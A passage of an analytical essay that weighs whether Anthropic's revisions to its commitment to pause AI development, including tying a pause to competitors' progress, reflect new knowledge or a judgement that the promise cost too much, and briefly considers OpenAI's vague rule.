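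Another test is whether the stated reason explains the particular change. The trouble with the sixfold margin explains why Anthropic dropped it, but the difficulty of testing for biological risk doesn't explain why a pause should depend on Anthropic's lead. A developer that changes its limits only because it has learned more should also sometimes find that a limit is too loose. Anthropic did make some changes in that direction, adding a threshold for state weapons programmes and giving outsiders a larger role in reviewing its reports. But its changes to the promise to pause have mostly weakened it, apart from the April reminder that Anthropic might stop voluntarily.

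On this evidence, Anthropic seems to have made its technical revisions mostly because it had learned more. Its decision to make pausing depend on competitors looks more like a judgement that keeping the promise would be too great a sacrifice, although the company said so fairly openly. OpenAI's response to Astra is harder to classify because its rule was too vague for anyone to say clearly that the company had broken it.

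If the developer in the running case set a limit of 0.2% but added a clause like Anthropic's, the limit would lapse as soon as a rival came close. None of the 2026 pauses tested whether a developer would hold back for a year while a rival went ahead.
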